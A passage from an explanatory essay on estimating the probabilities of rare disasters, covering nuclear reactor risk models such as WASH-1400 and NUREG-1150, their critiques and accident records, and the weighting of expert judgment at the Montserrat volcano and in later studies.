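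That may be too strict. Most mistakes in a physics paper do not create a way for a collider to destroy the planet, so a value well below 0.15% is quite plausible. But there is no record of how often disasters have followed flawed safety arguments, so the lower value can't be confirmed that way, and physicists who accept it are relying on their general understanding of how the world works.

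## Nuclear reactors: accident sequences listed in advance

Physicists could test their fears about colliders against the Moon and the stars. There is no comparable natural test for a nuclear power plant, so engineers use a risk model. Its usual result is a core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year) in which fuel overheats badly enough to threaten a dangerous release of radioactive material.

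### From a power cut to a damaged core

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so pumps must keep cooling it, and most pumps need electricity. An event tree starts from one event and works forward through what could happen next. Suppose a plant has two diesel generators in case the grid fails, which happens once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year. Starting from a grid failure, the tree branches on whether at least one generator runs. If neither does, the operators have to restore grid power before the core is damaged, and they are too late in 1 case out of 10.

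To complete the event tree, the analyst needs the probability that neither generator runs. The analyst calculates it with a fault tree, which traces a failure back to its causes and connects them with "or" and "and". A generator is unavailable if it fails to start, which happens 1 time in 100, or if it is down for maintenance, which is true 1% of the time. Because either cause is enough, the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.02. The plant loses emergency power only if generator A and generator B are both unavailable, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004.

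| After the grid fails | Calculation | Times per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator runs | 0.05 × 0.9996 | 0.04998 | Core safe |
| Neither runs, but grid power returns in time | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 0.000018 | Core safe |
| Neither runs, and grid power returns too late | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 0.000002 | Core damage |

This path leads to core damage once in 500,000 years. A full assessment repeats the calculation for every starting event on the list and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage.

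### One cause, several failures

Multiplying 0.02 by 0.02 is correct only if the generators fail independently. Suppose they draw fuel from the same tank, and contaminated fuel stops both on 1 occasion in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Once somebody has thought of it, it is easy to add to the fault tree, which then shows emergency power being lost if both generators fail separately or if the fuel is bad. The probability of losing emergency power rises from 0.0004 to 0.0014, and the frequency of core damage from 2 to 7 in a million per year.

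The shared tank also limits how much the plant gains from adding generators. If all failures were independent, a third generator would cut the frequency by a factor of 50, to 4 in 100 million. With the shared tank, it cuts the frequency only from 7 to about 5 in a million, and more generators would not lower it further because they would all burn the same fuel.

Sometimes the starting event is the shared cause. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and in March 2011 a tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju (2014) calculates in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years.

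Dependence can also arise when starting events are more frequent while a plant's protections are down. The core damage frequency is the rate of starting events multiplied by the share of those events that occur while the protections are down. Analysts commonly use the share of time the protections are down instead. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) argue in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* that this substitution biases the result downward. Suppose the protections are down 1% of the time, and starting events come once in ten years while the protections are up but once a year while they are down, perhaps because the same storms cause starting events and disable the protections. The average rate of starting events is then 0.109 a year, and 1% of that is 0.00109. The true core damage frequency is 1% of one a year, or 0.01, about nine times as high.

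### The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

At first, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, did not calculate accident probabilities. It required reactor designers to prepare for accidents that engineers considered credible, such as a loss of outside power, but not for a meteor strike. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel 2016) describes an early attempt to estimate probabilities. In 1953 the chief statistician at General Electric's Hanford site proposed estimating the chance of a disaster by examining each event in the chain separately and combining the results. Within eight months the company found that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both reactors and statistics.

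By 1971 the aerospace industry had developed fault trees that engineers could apply to reactors. The AEC began the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) in 1972. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Saul Levine of the AEC led a team of more than 50 people, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the final report in October 1975. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC account by the agency's historian, some AEC officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe.

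The team examined two plants in detail, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which represented the two main US reactor types. No commercial reactor had suffered a core melt, so the team could not calculate a rate from past accidents. It took failure rates for valves, pumps and human actions from nuclear plants where possible and otherwise from other industries, and asked experienced engineers to estimate the rest. It expressed nearly every input as a range and used the trees to combine them into a probability of a core melt, which nobody estimated directly.

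*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), gives the study's result as about 0.005 core melts a year for 100 reactors, or 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study put the uncertainty at a factor of 5 in either direction, or from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000.

### What the Lewis report accepted and rejected

The study drew so much criticism that the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group, which included earlier critics and defenders of the study, published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

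The group accepted the method, arguing that fault and event trees only apply logic to engineering and so are not fundamentally flawed. It also accepted expert judgment for individual steps, provided that the experts had experience of similar events. Its example was horse racing, where the final betting odds agree closely with the results over many races. Bettors see the result of every race, so the comparison supports judgments about events that experts also see repeatedly, such as valves failing every few years. The group advised extra caution about steps with which nobody had any experience, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

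The review rejected much of the study's execution. The worst example was a calculation of how often three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures involve all three rods, they fail together 1 time in a million. WASH-1400 treated these figures as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, which is 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote, "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind." An ordinary average of the same two figures is 1 in 2 million, or 500 times as high, and the study had no good reason to choose one average over the other.

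The group preferred an estimate by NRC staff that started from an observed failure. A test at a US-designed reactor in Germany had found its emergency shutdown system out of order, the only such case in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault goes undetected for two weeks on average. The system is therefore out of order about 0.006% of the time, four to five times WASH-1400's estimate. Where data were too thin even for this method, the group recommended giving bounds instead of a single number.

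The group could not tell whether the overall figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. WASH-1400 took cautious values from regulatory practice and gave little credit to operators who improvise during an accident, which biased the figure upward. Other choices, especially the weak treatment of failures with shared causes, biased it downward. But the group was sure that the study's factor of 5 understated the uncertainty. The study had carried some errors only part of the way through the calculation, and had extended its results from two reactors to 100 without widening the range. Many of the other reactors lacked an automatic device that, at Peach Bottom, cut the calculated chance of a core melt after a failed shutdown by a factor of ten.

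### Was the list complete?

A reactor has perhaps billions of possible accident paths, and WASH-1400 kept a small number of them. Lewis and colleagues wrote that no such list can be mathematically complete, so they asked whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the total risk. They could not agree, though nobody had found such a path in three years. Some members argued that if important unlisted paths existed, several hundred reactor-years of operation should have produced early signs of them. They concluded that these paths could raise the total risk by a small factor at most. Others had what their report called "a nagging uncertainty". One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to show that core melts were much rarer than experience alone could establish.

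A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 had been one possible early sign. It disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the builders had not kept the systems' cables apart as the rules required. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all 11 relief valves, and the only remaining source of cooling water was a small pump meant for another purpose, but they repaired the valves in time. WASH-1400 did not list fire among the important causes of accidents.

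An appendix to WASH-1400 put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have led to a core melt at 1 in 300. The last four valves ran on compressed air and stopped working when the operators had used up the supply. The appendix instead assumed that the valves could have failed at any moment, with an average delay of five and a half hours, which implies a 63% chance that they would fail earlier than they did. Lewis and colleagues compared the valves to a car that has just driven 250 miles on a full tank. The same formula would give the car a reasonable chance of driving 500 miles on its next full tank.

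For shared causes, the group suggested listing the events that start them, and named eight: fire, earthquakes, violence, explosions and flying objects, massive electrical failure, human error, floods and tsunamis, and tornadoes and hurricanes. It considered such events mostly known and countable, so a plant could be protected against each one without tracing every path that might follow. This is a good argument that the inputs can be listed for a finished plant, although people can keep adding new entries under "human error" and "violence".

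Later additions to the models give both sides of the group some support. After Browns Ferry, analysts built detailed models of fires. A French study then found that the risk while a reactor is shut down or at low power can, under some conditions, match the risk at full power. The early studies had left out those periods, so including them could double the estimated risk. The list did have important gaps, but analysts were able to find and fill them because the plants changed little for decades.

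### The industry's reply

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, agreed with most of the Lewis report but not with leaving open whether the estimate was high or low. EPRI concluded that WASH-1400's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and, at worst, too low by a factor of less than 4. It also found the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

The *Nuclear Technology* article *WASH-1400* (1981) compared the study with the operating records of US commercial reactors, the world's reactors and US Navy reactors. It concluded that the study could have underestimated the frequency by at most a factor of 4, which would make it about 1 in 5,000. The industry had an interest in a low figure, so its reassurance about the central estimate deserves some caution. Its agreement that the error bars were too narrow is stronger evidence, because it had no such interest in that conclusion.

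### NUREG-1150 and its experts

The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, appeared as a draft in 1987 and in final form in 1990. It covered Surry and Peach Bottom again, along with Grand Gulf, Sequoyah and Zion. The study used formal expert elicitation where data were lacking. Panels of specialists estimated, for example, how often the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps would fail and how much pressure a containment building could withstand.

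*Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) describes the principles behind the procedure, which responded to earlier criticism. The organisers chose experts for the diversity of their opinions, trained them in giving probabilities and in resisting common biases, and documented the results fully. The study then averaged the probability distributions within each panel with equal weights, so the result is wide if the experts disagree widely. These steps protect against a one-sided panel and let outsiders inspect the reasoning, but they do not test whether any expert was well calibrated.

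The NRC's *Perspectives on Frequency of Core Damage*, a chapter of the final report, shows how much uncertainty remained. For accidents that begin inside the plant, other than fires, the upper end of the 90% range for core damage frequency was between 10 and 100 times the lower end. The risk from earthquakes was even harder to estimate. Two institutions had produced different estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, and the study reported separate results for each.

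The chapter also includes a warning to view core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution, because the models left some events out. The clearest case was Grand Gulf, where the median was about 1 in a million but the range extended above 1 in 100,000 even before allowing for missing events. By the completeness equation, an unlisted accident sequence with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would raise an estimate of 1 in 20,000 by only a fifth, but would make an estimate of 1 in a million 11 times as high.

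At both plants that WASH-1400 had studied, the new medians were lower than the old ones, although the ranges overlapped. The plants had changed in the meantime, so the lower medians don't show that the old estimates were too high. At Surry, the owners had connected the safety systems of two neighbouring reactors so that each could back up the other. Analysts had also discovered that failing pump seals could drain a reactor, a sequence missing from WASH-1400. This discovery raised the estimated frequency of small leaks tenfold, but it affected the overall estimate less than the improvements did.

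### Eight accidents in 15,000 reactor-years

By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors in which a significant amount of fuel melted during that time, which is one per 1,906 reactor-years. The eight were two at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980), Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986), Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three at Fukushima in Japan (2011).

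If accidents are independent and every reactor has the same constant rate, the number of accidents follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events. If the expected number is m, the probability of exactly n accidents is m^n × e^(−m) / n!. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, m is about 1.5, and the probability of eight or more accidents is about 2 in 10,000.

| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of eight or more | Chance of six or more |
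|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 7.6 | 49% | 77% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | about 2 in 10,000 | about 5 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | about 6 in a trillion | about 15 in a billion |

The last column counts Fukushima as one accident. Raju thinks this is wrong, because all three reactors contributed to the total reactor-years. He is right about the average rate, but the Poisson formula also requires independent events, and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so six accidents is the better count for this test. With that count, a rate of 1 in 10,000 is much less implausible, although still unlikely, and 1 in 100,000 remains implausible.

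The count also depends on what qualifies as an accident. Siu and colleagues list estimates published after Fukushima that use from 3 to 11 events and arrive at rates from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Risk models also define core damage differently. In some it begins when the water falls to a set level and nobody expects it to rise again soon, and in others when the fuel reaches a certain temperature. At Three Mile Island, about 40 minutes passed between the first damage to the fuel and the first melting. A model that counts damage from the earlier point should predict more accidents than a record that includes only melted fuel, so this difference in definitions cannot explain why the recorded accident rate is higher than the models predict.

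The strongest objection is that the pooled rate combines unlike reactors. The Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled, and Chernobyl was a Soviet graphite design that no US plant resembles. The average rate may not describe any reactor in the pool. If nine tenths of the reactors had an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 and the rest had a rate of 1 in 200, the average would be about 1 in 2,000, which is close to the observed rate. The record is strong evidence that the world's reactors did not have an average rate of 1 in 100,000, but it doesn't show which group a particular plant belongs to.

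Reactors have also improved, in part because of these accidents. Raju allows for this with a model in which the accident rate falls steadily as experience accumulates. When he counts the Fukushima reactors separately, he still finds a probability of less than 1 in a trillion that the true rate is as low as the 7 in 10 million that the French company Areva calculated for its EPR design. But his model allows for at most a fiftyfold improvement since the first commercial reactors, and Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the average rate in the record. The model's assumptions therefore rule out most of the improvement that Areva claims, whatever the data show. His result is a good reason to doubt such claims without separate evidence for them. It does not justify his broader conclusion that the record proves the method seriously flawed, since the accidents happened at older plants, for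 which analysts had often calculated much higher frequencies.

### The regulator's answer

The NRC began the project that Siu and colleagues describe because critics had pointed out this gap between the models and the record. Siu and colleagues reply that global statistics don't account for differences between plants in design, site, procedures and regulator, or for the many changes plants have made after past accidents. Even within the United States, calculated core damage frequencies differ between plants by more than a factor of ten, so a regulator deciding about one plant needs a model of that plant.

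The report gives recent calculations for 61 US reactors. They range from about 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. The average matches WASH-1400's figure largely by coincidence, because WASH-1400 did not quantify the risks from earthquakes, fires or floods.

The US record is compatible with that average. American reactors had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At a risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of accidents was 0.19, and the chance of at least one was about 17%. From the same record, Siu and colleagues derive a statistical estimate of about 1 in 3,300, with a 90% range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. The record is so short that it is also compatible with a risk several times higher than the models' average.

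The models therefore have less confirmation than the regulator's reply may suggest. The objection to treating plants as interchangeable is sound, but it shows only that the world record is a poor measure of US risk, not that the plant models are right. There is better evidence for parts of the models. The NRC has compared the failure rates in its models with operating experience and found them generally consistent, but no similar comparison exists for whole accident sequences. Siu and colleagues concede that large differences between global statistics and the models can usefully prompt analysts to re-examine their standard practices.

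### Ranking weaknesses and stating absolute risk

A plant model can be useful even if its estimate of total risk is wrong. WASH-1400 found that a problem with one kind of valve contributed most to the risk at Surry's type of reactor, and the affected plants had dealt with it by 1978. The study also identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as major contributors. In September 1978, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this finding. Six months later, a small loss of coolant and operator errors destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. The NRC had by then disavowed the study's executive summary, but according to the NRC historian, the accident revived the study's method.

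Comparisons within one plant are more reliable than totals because many errors cancel. Suppose a plant's calculated core damage frequency is 50 in a million per reactor-year, of which power cuts contribute 30. A new generator would reduce those 30 to 3, lowering the total to 23. If the model omits an accident sequence that is unrelated to power cuts and adds another 100, the true total before the change is 150, three times the calculated one, but the generator still removes 27. For this reason, the NRC often looks at the calculated change when an owner wants to modify a plant, and it treats an increase of less than 1 in a million per reactor-year as very small.

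Comparing different plants is harder, because their models may have missed different things. NUREG-1150 found with fairly high confidence that accidents beginning inside the plant were less frequent at Grand Gulf than at Surry or Sequoyah, but it could not rank Surry against Sequoyah. In both kinds of comparison, a ranking covers only the accident sequences on the list, so an owner who used WASH-1400 to set priorities in 1975 would have fixed the valve and neglected the cables.

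A statement of absolute risk needs much more, because the model has to include every important route to an accident and the errors no longer cancel. Published ranges help little. According to Siu and colleagues, they typically reflect uncertainty about the inputs but leave out uncertainty about the model itself, as well as sabotage, ageing and whatever nobody has thought of. For existing US plants, a figure of about 1 in 20,000 is defensible as an order of magnitude, because decades of operation support the component failure rates, analysts have had time to find gaps in the list of accident sequences, and the national record is at least compatible with the figure.

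The calculated frequencies for new designs run from about 2 in a million down to 4 in 100 million, all below the level at which NUREG-1150 advised caution. Designers have removed many of the weaknesses known from earlier models, so the new plants may well be safer. But EPRs would have to run for about 4 million reactor-years without an accident to confirm Areva's figure for that design with 95% confidence.

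## The Montserrat volcano: weighting experts by tested accuracy

NUREG-1150 gave every expert on a panel the same weight. But when a volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active in 1995, the scientists advising the authorities took a test of how well they judged uncertainty, and those who scored higher had more influence on the group's probabilities.

### What officials had to decide

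The Soufrière Hills volcano takes up about a third of Montserrat and had been quiet for about 400 years before steam explosions began in July 1995. Thick lava then formed a dome over the vent. When a dome collapses, it can release a pyroclastic flow, an avalanche of hot gas, ash and rock that kills about 90% of the people it reaches. In June 1997 one of these flows killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. The eruption also destroyed the main town, Plymouth. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the island's population fell from about 12,000 to just over 4,000.

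Officials had to decide where to draw the boundary of the exclusion zone. People could die if the zone was too small, but a large one would force residents from their homes, possibly unnecessarily. In 1976 the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe had evacuated people for several months because of a volcano that never fully erupted, while scientists argued in public about the danger. In *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, the risk specialist Willy Aspinall (2006) says this episode led him and a colleague to propose a formal method for pooling volcanologists' opinions. Montserrat was the first volcanic emergency in which scientists used such a method.

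A typical question was how likely lava was to return to the surface within the next year, before any other significant development. Aspinall (2013), in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*, reports one pooled answer of 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. The panel put such answers into an event tree like those used for reactors, and combined the tree with models of pyroclastic flows and a census of who lived where.

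This gave officials risks they could compare. In December 1997 the Montserrat Volcano Observatory put a resident's yearly chance of being killed by the volcano at 1 in 100 in the most dangerous area and 1 in 200,000 in the safest. It estimated a 9% to 13% chance that the volcano would kill at least one person in the next six months. If the 134 people still living in one restricted area moved north, that chance would fall to between 0.35% and 0.5%.

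### From test answers to weights

The panel pooled its opinions with the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology. The model begins with seed questions, whose answers the organisers know, or will soon know, and the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a 5% value, a 50% value and a 95% value, which are the numbers the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

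These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers will fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p and the observed shares s. The discrepancy between them is

I(s, p) = sum of s × ln(s / p) over the four intervals,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The discrepancy is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Even a perfectly calibrated expert will show some discrepancy by chance. With N seed questions, the quantity 2 × N × I(s, p) for such an expert approximately follows a standard curve, the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is therefore

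C = probability that a chi-squared value is greater than 2 × N × I(s, p).

A perfectly calibrated expert would score 0.5 or lower half the time, but 0.001 or lower only once in 1,000 tests. Poor calibration is therefore a much better explanation than bad luck for a score of 0.001.

Calibration alone would be too easy to achieve with very wide ranges. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true answers, five on each side of the middle value, would score 0.55. The model therefore also has an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the analyst sets an overall range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value. If r is the share of this overall range that lies in each of the expert's four intervals, then

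information = sum of p × ln(p / r) over the four intervals,

averaged over the questions. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions whose answers are all percentages. To keep the arithmetic simple, the overall range is always 0 to 100. Both experts give 50 as their middle value every time. Expert A always gives 25 and 75 as the outer values, and expert B always gives 40 and 60. One true answer is below 25, two are between 25 and 40, two between 40 and 50, two between 50 and 60, two between 60 and 75, and one above 75.

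| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Discrepancy, I(s, p) | 0.044 | 0.75 |
| 2 × N × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 15.0 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 |
| Share of the total weight | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Expert B is about three times as informative but misses six answers out of ten, when one miss would be normal. Calibration determines the result because it varies much more than information does. According to Aspinall, when ten experts answer twenty questions, their calibration scores can differ by a factor of more than 10,000, while their information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three. With a cutoff of 0.05, expert B would have no weight.

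The weights matter a great deal when experts disagree about a rare event. If A gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 10,000 and B gives it 1 in 100, the pooled probability with equal weights is about 1 in 200. With the weights in the table, it is about 1 in 6,000. With the cutoff, it is 1 in 10,000, a fiftyfold change from equal weights based on the answers to ten questions about percentages.

### Choosing how harsh the test should be

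Besides excluding poor judges of uncertainty, the cutoff works with the scoring formulas to ensure that, in the long run, experts can expect the greatest weight only by stating what they really believe. The theory does not determine where the cutoff should be, so analysts have to choose it. They commonly try several and keep the one that gives the combined expert the best score on the seed questions.

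Analysts also choose how strongly the test should separate experts. With more seed questions, the same discrepancy produces a lower calibration score, and with enough of them every imperfect expert would get the lowest score the software can compute. To prevent this, the analyst can replace N in the formula with a smaller number. In the example, cutting N to a third raises B's calibration score from 0.0018 to 0.17 and B's share of the weight from 0.7% to 36%. With the same answers from both experts and no cutoff, the pooled probability of the disaster rises from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 275.

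On Montserrat, more than 70 scientists and technicians took the test over the years. With N at its full value, the best scorer received 48,000 times the weight of the worst, and cutting N to a third reduced the ratio to 27. Aspinall writes that the people who commission an elicitation often find the narrower spread easier to accept. For a British study of dam safety, the organisers chose settings that gave at least six of the eleven experts some weight. Such adjustments may be sensible, since few panels would cooperate if only one member's opinion counted. But they make the weights depend partly on what the participants and sponsors will accept.

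The Montserrat questions were also a compromise. The organisers wrote them hurriedly in the first weeks of the crisis, and they were meant to test reasoning about volcanic hazards more than knowledge of the literature. One asked what percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide were caused by pyroclastic flows, and another asked for the published cost of a well-known evacuation. One advantage was that local technicians, who had watched the volcano every day, could earn as much influence as visiting professors.

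### How the Montserrat forecasts turned out

Members of the forecasting team later compared 110 of the panel's probabilities with what happened. They used the Brier skill score, which is

1 − (Brier score of the forecast / Brier score of a baseline forecast).

A positive score means the forecast did better than the baseline. Aspinall reports positive scores for 84 of the 110 forecasts, and for 61 of the 75 about threats to life. He adds that some of the failures in the life-threatening scenarios came from caution.

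This is better evidence than most elicitations of rare events produce, but the test was fairly easy. Aspinall and Wadge describe the baseline as "uninformed". If that means giving every event a probability of 50%, then a forecast of 10% for an event that doesn't occur has a skill score of 0.96, and a forecast of 1% has a score of 0.9996. Both count as successes, so the tally cannot show which was closer to the true probability. The outcomes were also linked, since one quiet year makes many forecasts correct at once. The result supports the panel's forecasts but doesn't show that the weights improved them, because the baseline was not an equal-weighted average of the same experts' opinions.

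Aspinall and Wadge also report that no hazard had surprised the scientists and that none had been larger than their scenarios allowed for. This suggests the list of scenarios was fairly complete, although the scientists had to extend it as they went. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Daily Report* (1996) for 26 November, the scientists changed the risk map that afternoon because part of the volcano, Galway's Wall, might fail without warning. A flank of the volcano did collapse on 26 December 1997. Sparks, Barclay and colleagues (2002), in *Generation of a debris avalanche and violent pyroclastic density current*, report that the instability was first recognised 14 months earlier, more than a year after the eruption began. New hazards can emerge during an eruption, but in this case observers saw the signs in time.

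A single decision is harder to evaluate. In 2002 the dome kept growing, and the panel feared a collapse into the inhabited Belham Valley to the north-west. Sparks and Aspinall explain in *Volcanic Activity* how the panel estimated the risk for the next six months. Records of earlier flows suggested that a collapse of 3 million cubic metres would probably reach the lower valley, and that one of 10 million would reach the sea. The experts estimated what the records could not show, such as the chance that the dome would start growing in another direction or that the eruption would stop first. In the panel's model, an evacuation reduced the risk of multiple deaths tenfold, and the authorities cleared the area on 8 October 2002. In July 2003 the dome collapsed to the east, and residents returned the following month. The panel had included collapses in other directions among the possible outcomes,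 so the valley's escape does not show that the forecast was wrong.

Some forecasts cannot be scored until someone defines the event. Sparks and Aspinall also estimated how long the eruption would last, using a reference class of 137 dome-building eruptions. After 94 months, they gave it a 3% chance of ending within another six months and a 50% chance of lasting at least 20 years in total. Lava stopped emerging about two months later, in July 2003, but returned in 2005. In *An overview of the eruption of Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, Wadge, Voight and colleagues list five phases of lava extrusion, the last of which ended in February 2010. If the eruption ended then, it lasted less than 15 years. But Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025) describes continuing low-level unrest and says lava could still return. If this unrest is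 part of the same eruption, the eruption has lasted more than 30 years.

It is also hard to tell how much the forecasts influenced officials. Aspinall and Wadge found few, if any, decisions about the zone boundaries that they could trace to a particular piece of the panel's advice, although most were consistent with it. The volcano had killed nobody since June 1997, even though several later flows came closer to populated areas. The observatory's daily monitoring also contributed to that record, so the elicitation does not fully explain it.

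### Evidence from 49 other panels

Other fields have since used the classical model, and their seed questions provide a larger test. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) analysed 49 studies from 2006 onwards, on subjects including volcanoes, air traffic control and invasive fish. Of the 516 experts, only 133, or about 26%, had calibration scores above 0.05. A well-calibrated expert would do as badly as the other 383 less than 5% of the time. Most panels had at least one or two members who scored above 0.05. The calibration scores of a panel's best and worst members usually differed by a factor of at least 10,000.

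These results are a strong argument against trusting an expert's stated range without a test. They don't establish whether weighting experts by their test scores produces a better combined forecast than weighting them equally. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when the forecasts were scored on the seed questions. But this comparison favours performance weights, because the same questions were used to set them.

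Cross-validation is a fairer test. With ten seed questions, the analyst sets the weights using eight and compares the forecasts on the other two, then repeats this for all 45 possible pairs and averages the results. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their score was 1.63 times as high on average (geometric mean).

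Performance weights had the advantage only because they gave narrower ranges. On the questions held back, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43, but performance weights were more informative by enough to outweigh this. For a company forecasting costs, a narrower range may well be worth a slight loss of reliability. An official worried about a disaster cares most about the upper end of the range, and has more to lose if it is too low.

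A study of deaths caused by pollution from the 1991 Gulf War shows how much the choice of weights can matter. The experts' best estimates were 13, 32, 54, 110, 164 and 2,874. Equal weights gave 82 deaths with a 90% range of 18 to 400, and performance weights gave 35 with a 90% range of 16 to 54. A United Nations commission rejected the study as evidence for a compensation claim because it was "not actual data". Nobody knows the true number, so the case can't show which weighting was better. But anyone who used the performance-weighted range would have been nearly certain that there were fewer than 100 deaths, even though half the experts' best estimates were above 100.

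Performance weighting clearly improved single best estimates. The median of the performance-weighted forecast reduced errors by 58% compared with a simple average of the experts' medians. The median of an equally weighted average of their full distributions reduced errors by 29% against the same baseline.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of the real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but this happened in 20. Some experts therefore seem to be consistently better calibrated than others, at least across the questions of one test. Cooke has an interest in his method's success, but he has made the data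 public, so critics can repeat the analysis.

### Does a good test score carry over?

The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that any of this justifies the weights. As Rae and Alexander summarise their argument, seed questions largely test how well people express uncertainty as probabilities. Someone who knows little about volcanoes but knows how uncertain they are can outscore a volcanologist who knows far more but gives ranges that are too narrow. Bolger and Rowe see no reason to think that the higher scorer will do better on the target question, the one the organisers need answered.

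Cooke replies that the weights are meant to identify well-calibrated experts, not those whose best estimates are most accurate. He sees no reason to think that calibration on the seed questions will not carry over to the target questions.

The two experts in the earlier example fit both descriptions. Their best estimates were identical, and so equally accurate, yet A received nearly all the weight. Cooke considers this correct because B's ranges were misleading. But if B had also known more about the subject, the model would have discarded that knowledge along with the overconfidence. An analyst who knew that B's ranges were too narrow could widen them and keep B's best estimates.

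Cross-validation and the shuffling test show that calibration carries over from some seed questions to others on the same test, which is strong evidence against the view that the scores are mere noise. They do not show that calibration carries over to target questions of a different kind, because seed questions have answers that can be checked during a study and many target questions do not.

An elicitation on the virus XMRV shows that experts tested on seed questions can still be wrong about the target question. Some laboratories had reported finding the virus in patients, and health officials wanted to know whether it threatened the blood supply. The organisers tested leading specialists on 15 seed questions and then asked how common the infection was. According to Aspinall, the weighted answer for adults in the United States was 1 in 279, with a range from 1 in 12 to 1 in 305,500, and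 the group considered its estimates reasonable. Researchers later traced the apparent infections to laboratory contamination. The question had wrongly assumed that the reported infections were real, and testing the experts on seed questions did not protect against that error. One failure is little evidence of how often this happens, but reweighting the members of a panel cannot correct a mistake they all share.

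### Ice sheets and sea level

Cooke's assumption is harder to check for long-range forecasts. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published an elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. Its forecasts are for decades ahead, so nobody will be able to check the main answers in time to correct the weights. The study used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, more of both than most studies.

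Even so, the weights were unstable. Cooke and colleagues set aside three seed questions at a time, which can be done in 560 ways, and recalculated the weights from the other 13. Only eight of the 20 experts received any weight. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 (no influence) to 1 (all the influence), depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports their method in general but does not validate the particular weights used in any one study.

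That distinction matters to a coastal planner, who has to use a single forecast. If several of the seven experts hold similar views about the ice, the instability does little harm. If they disagree, the recommended height of a sea wall could depend on a few seed questions. The analyst can at least make this dependence visible by reporting the equal-weighted result beside the performance-weighted one and showing how both change when a question is left out.

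Another difficulty is that seed questions for such a study can only cover what scientists can already measure, such as recent changes in the ice. Good calibration on those questions is relevant if future melting follows the same processes. But a very large rise in sea level might depend on processes that hardly operate today, and an expert can be well calibrated about a slowly changing ice sheet without knowing when it will start to break up.

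### Seed questions for a rare event

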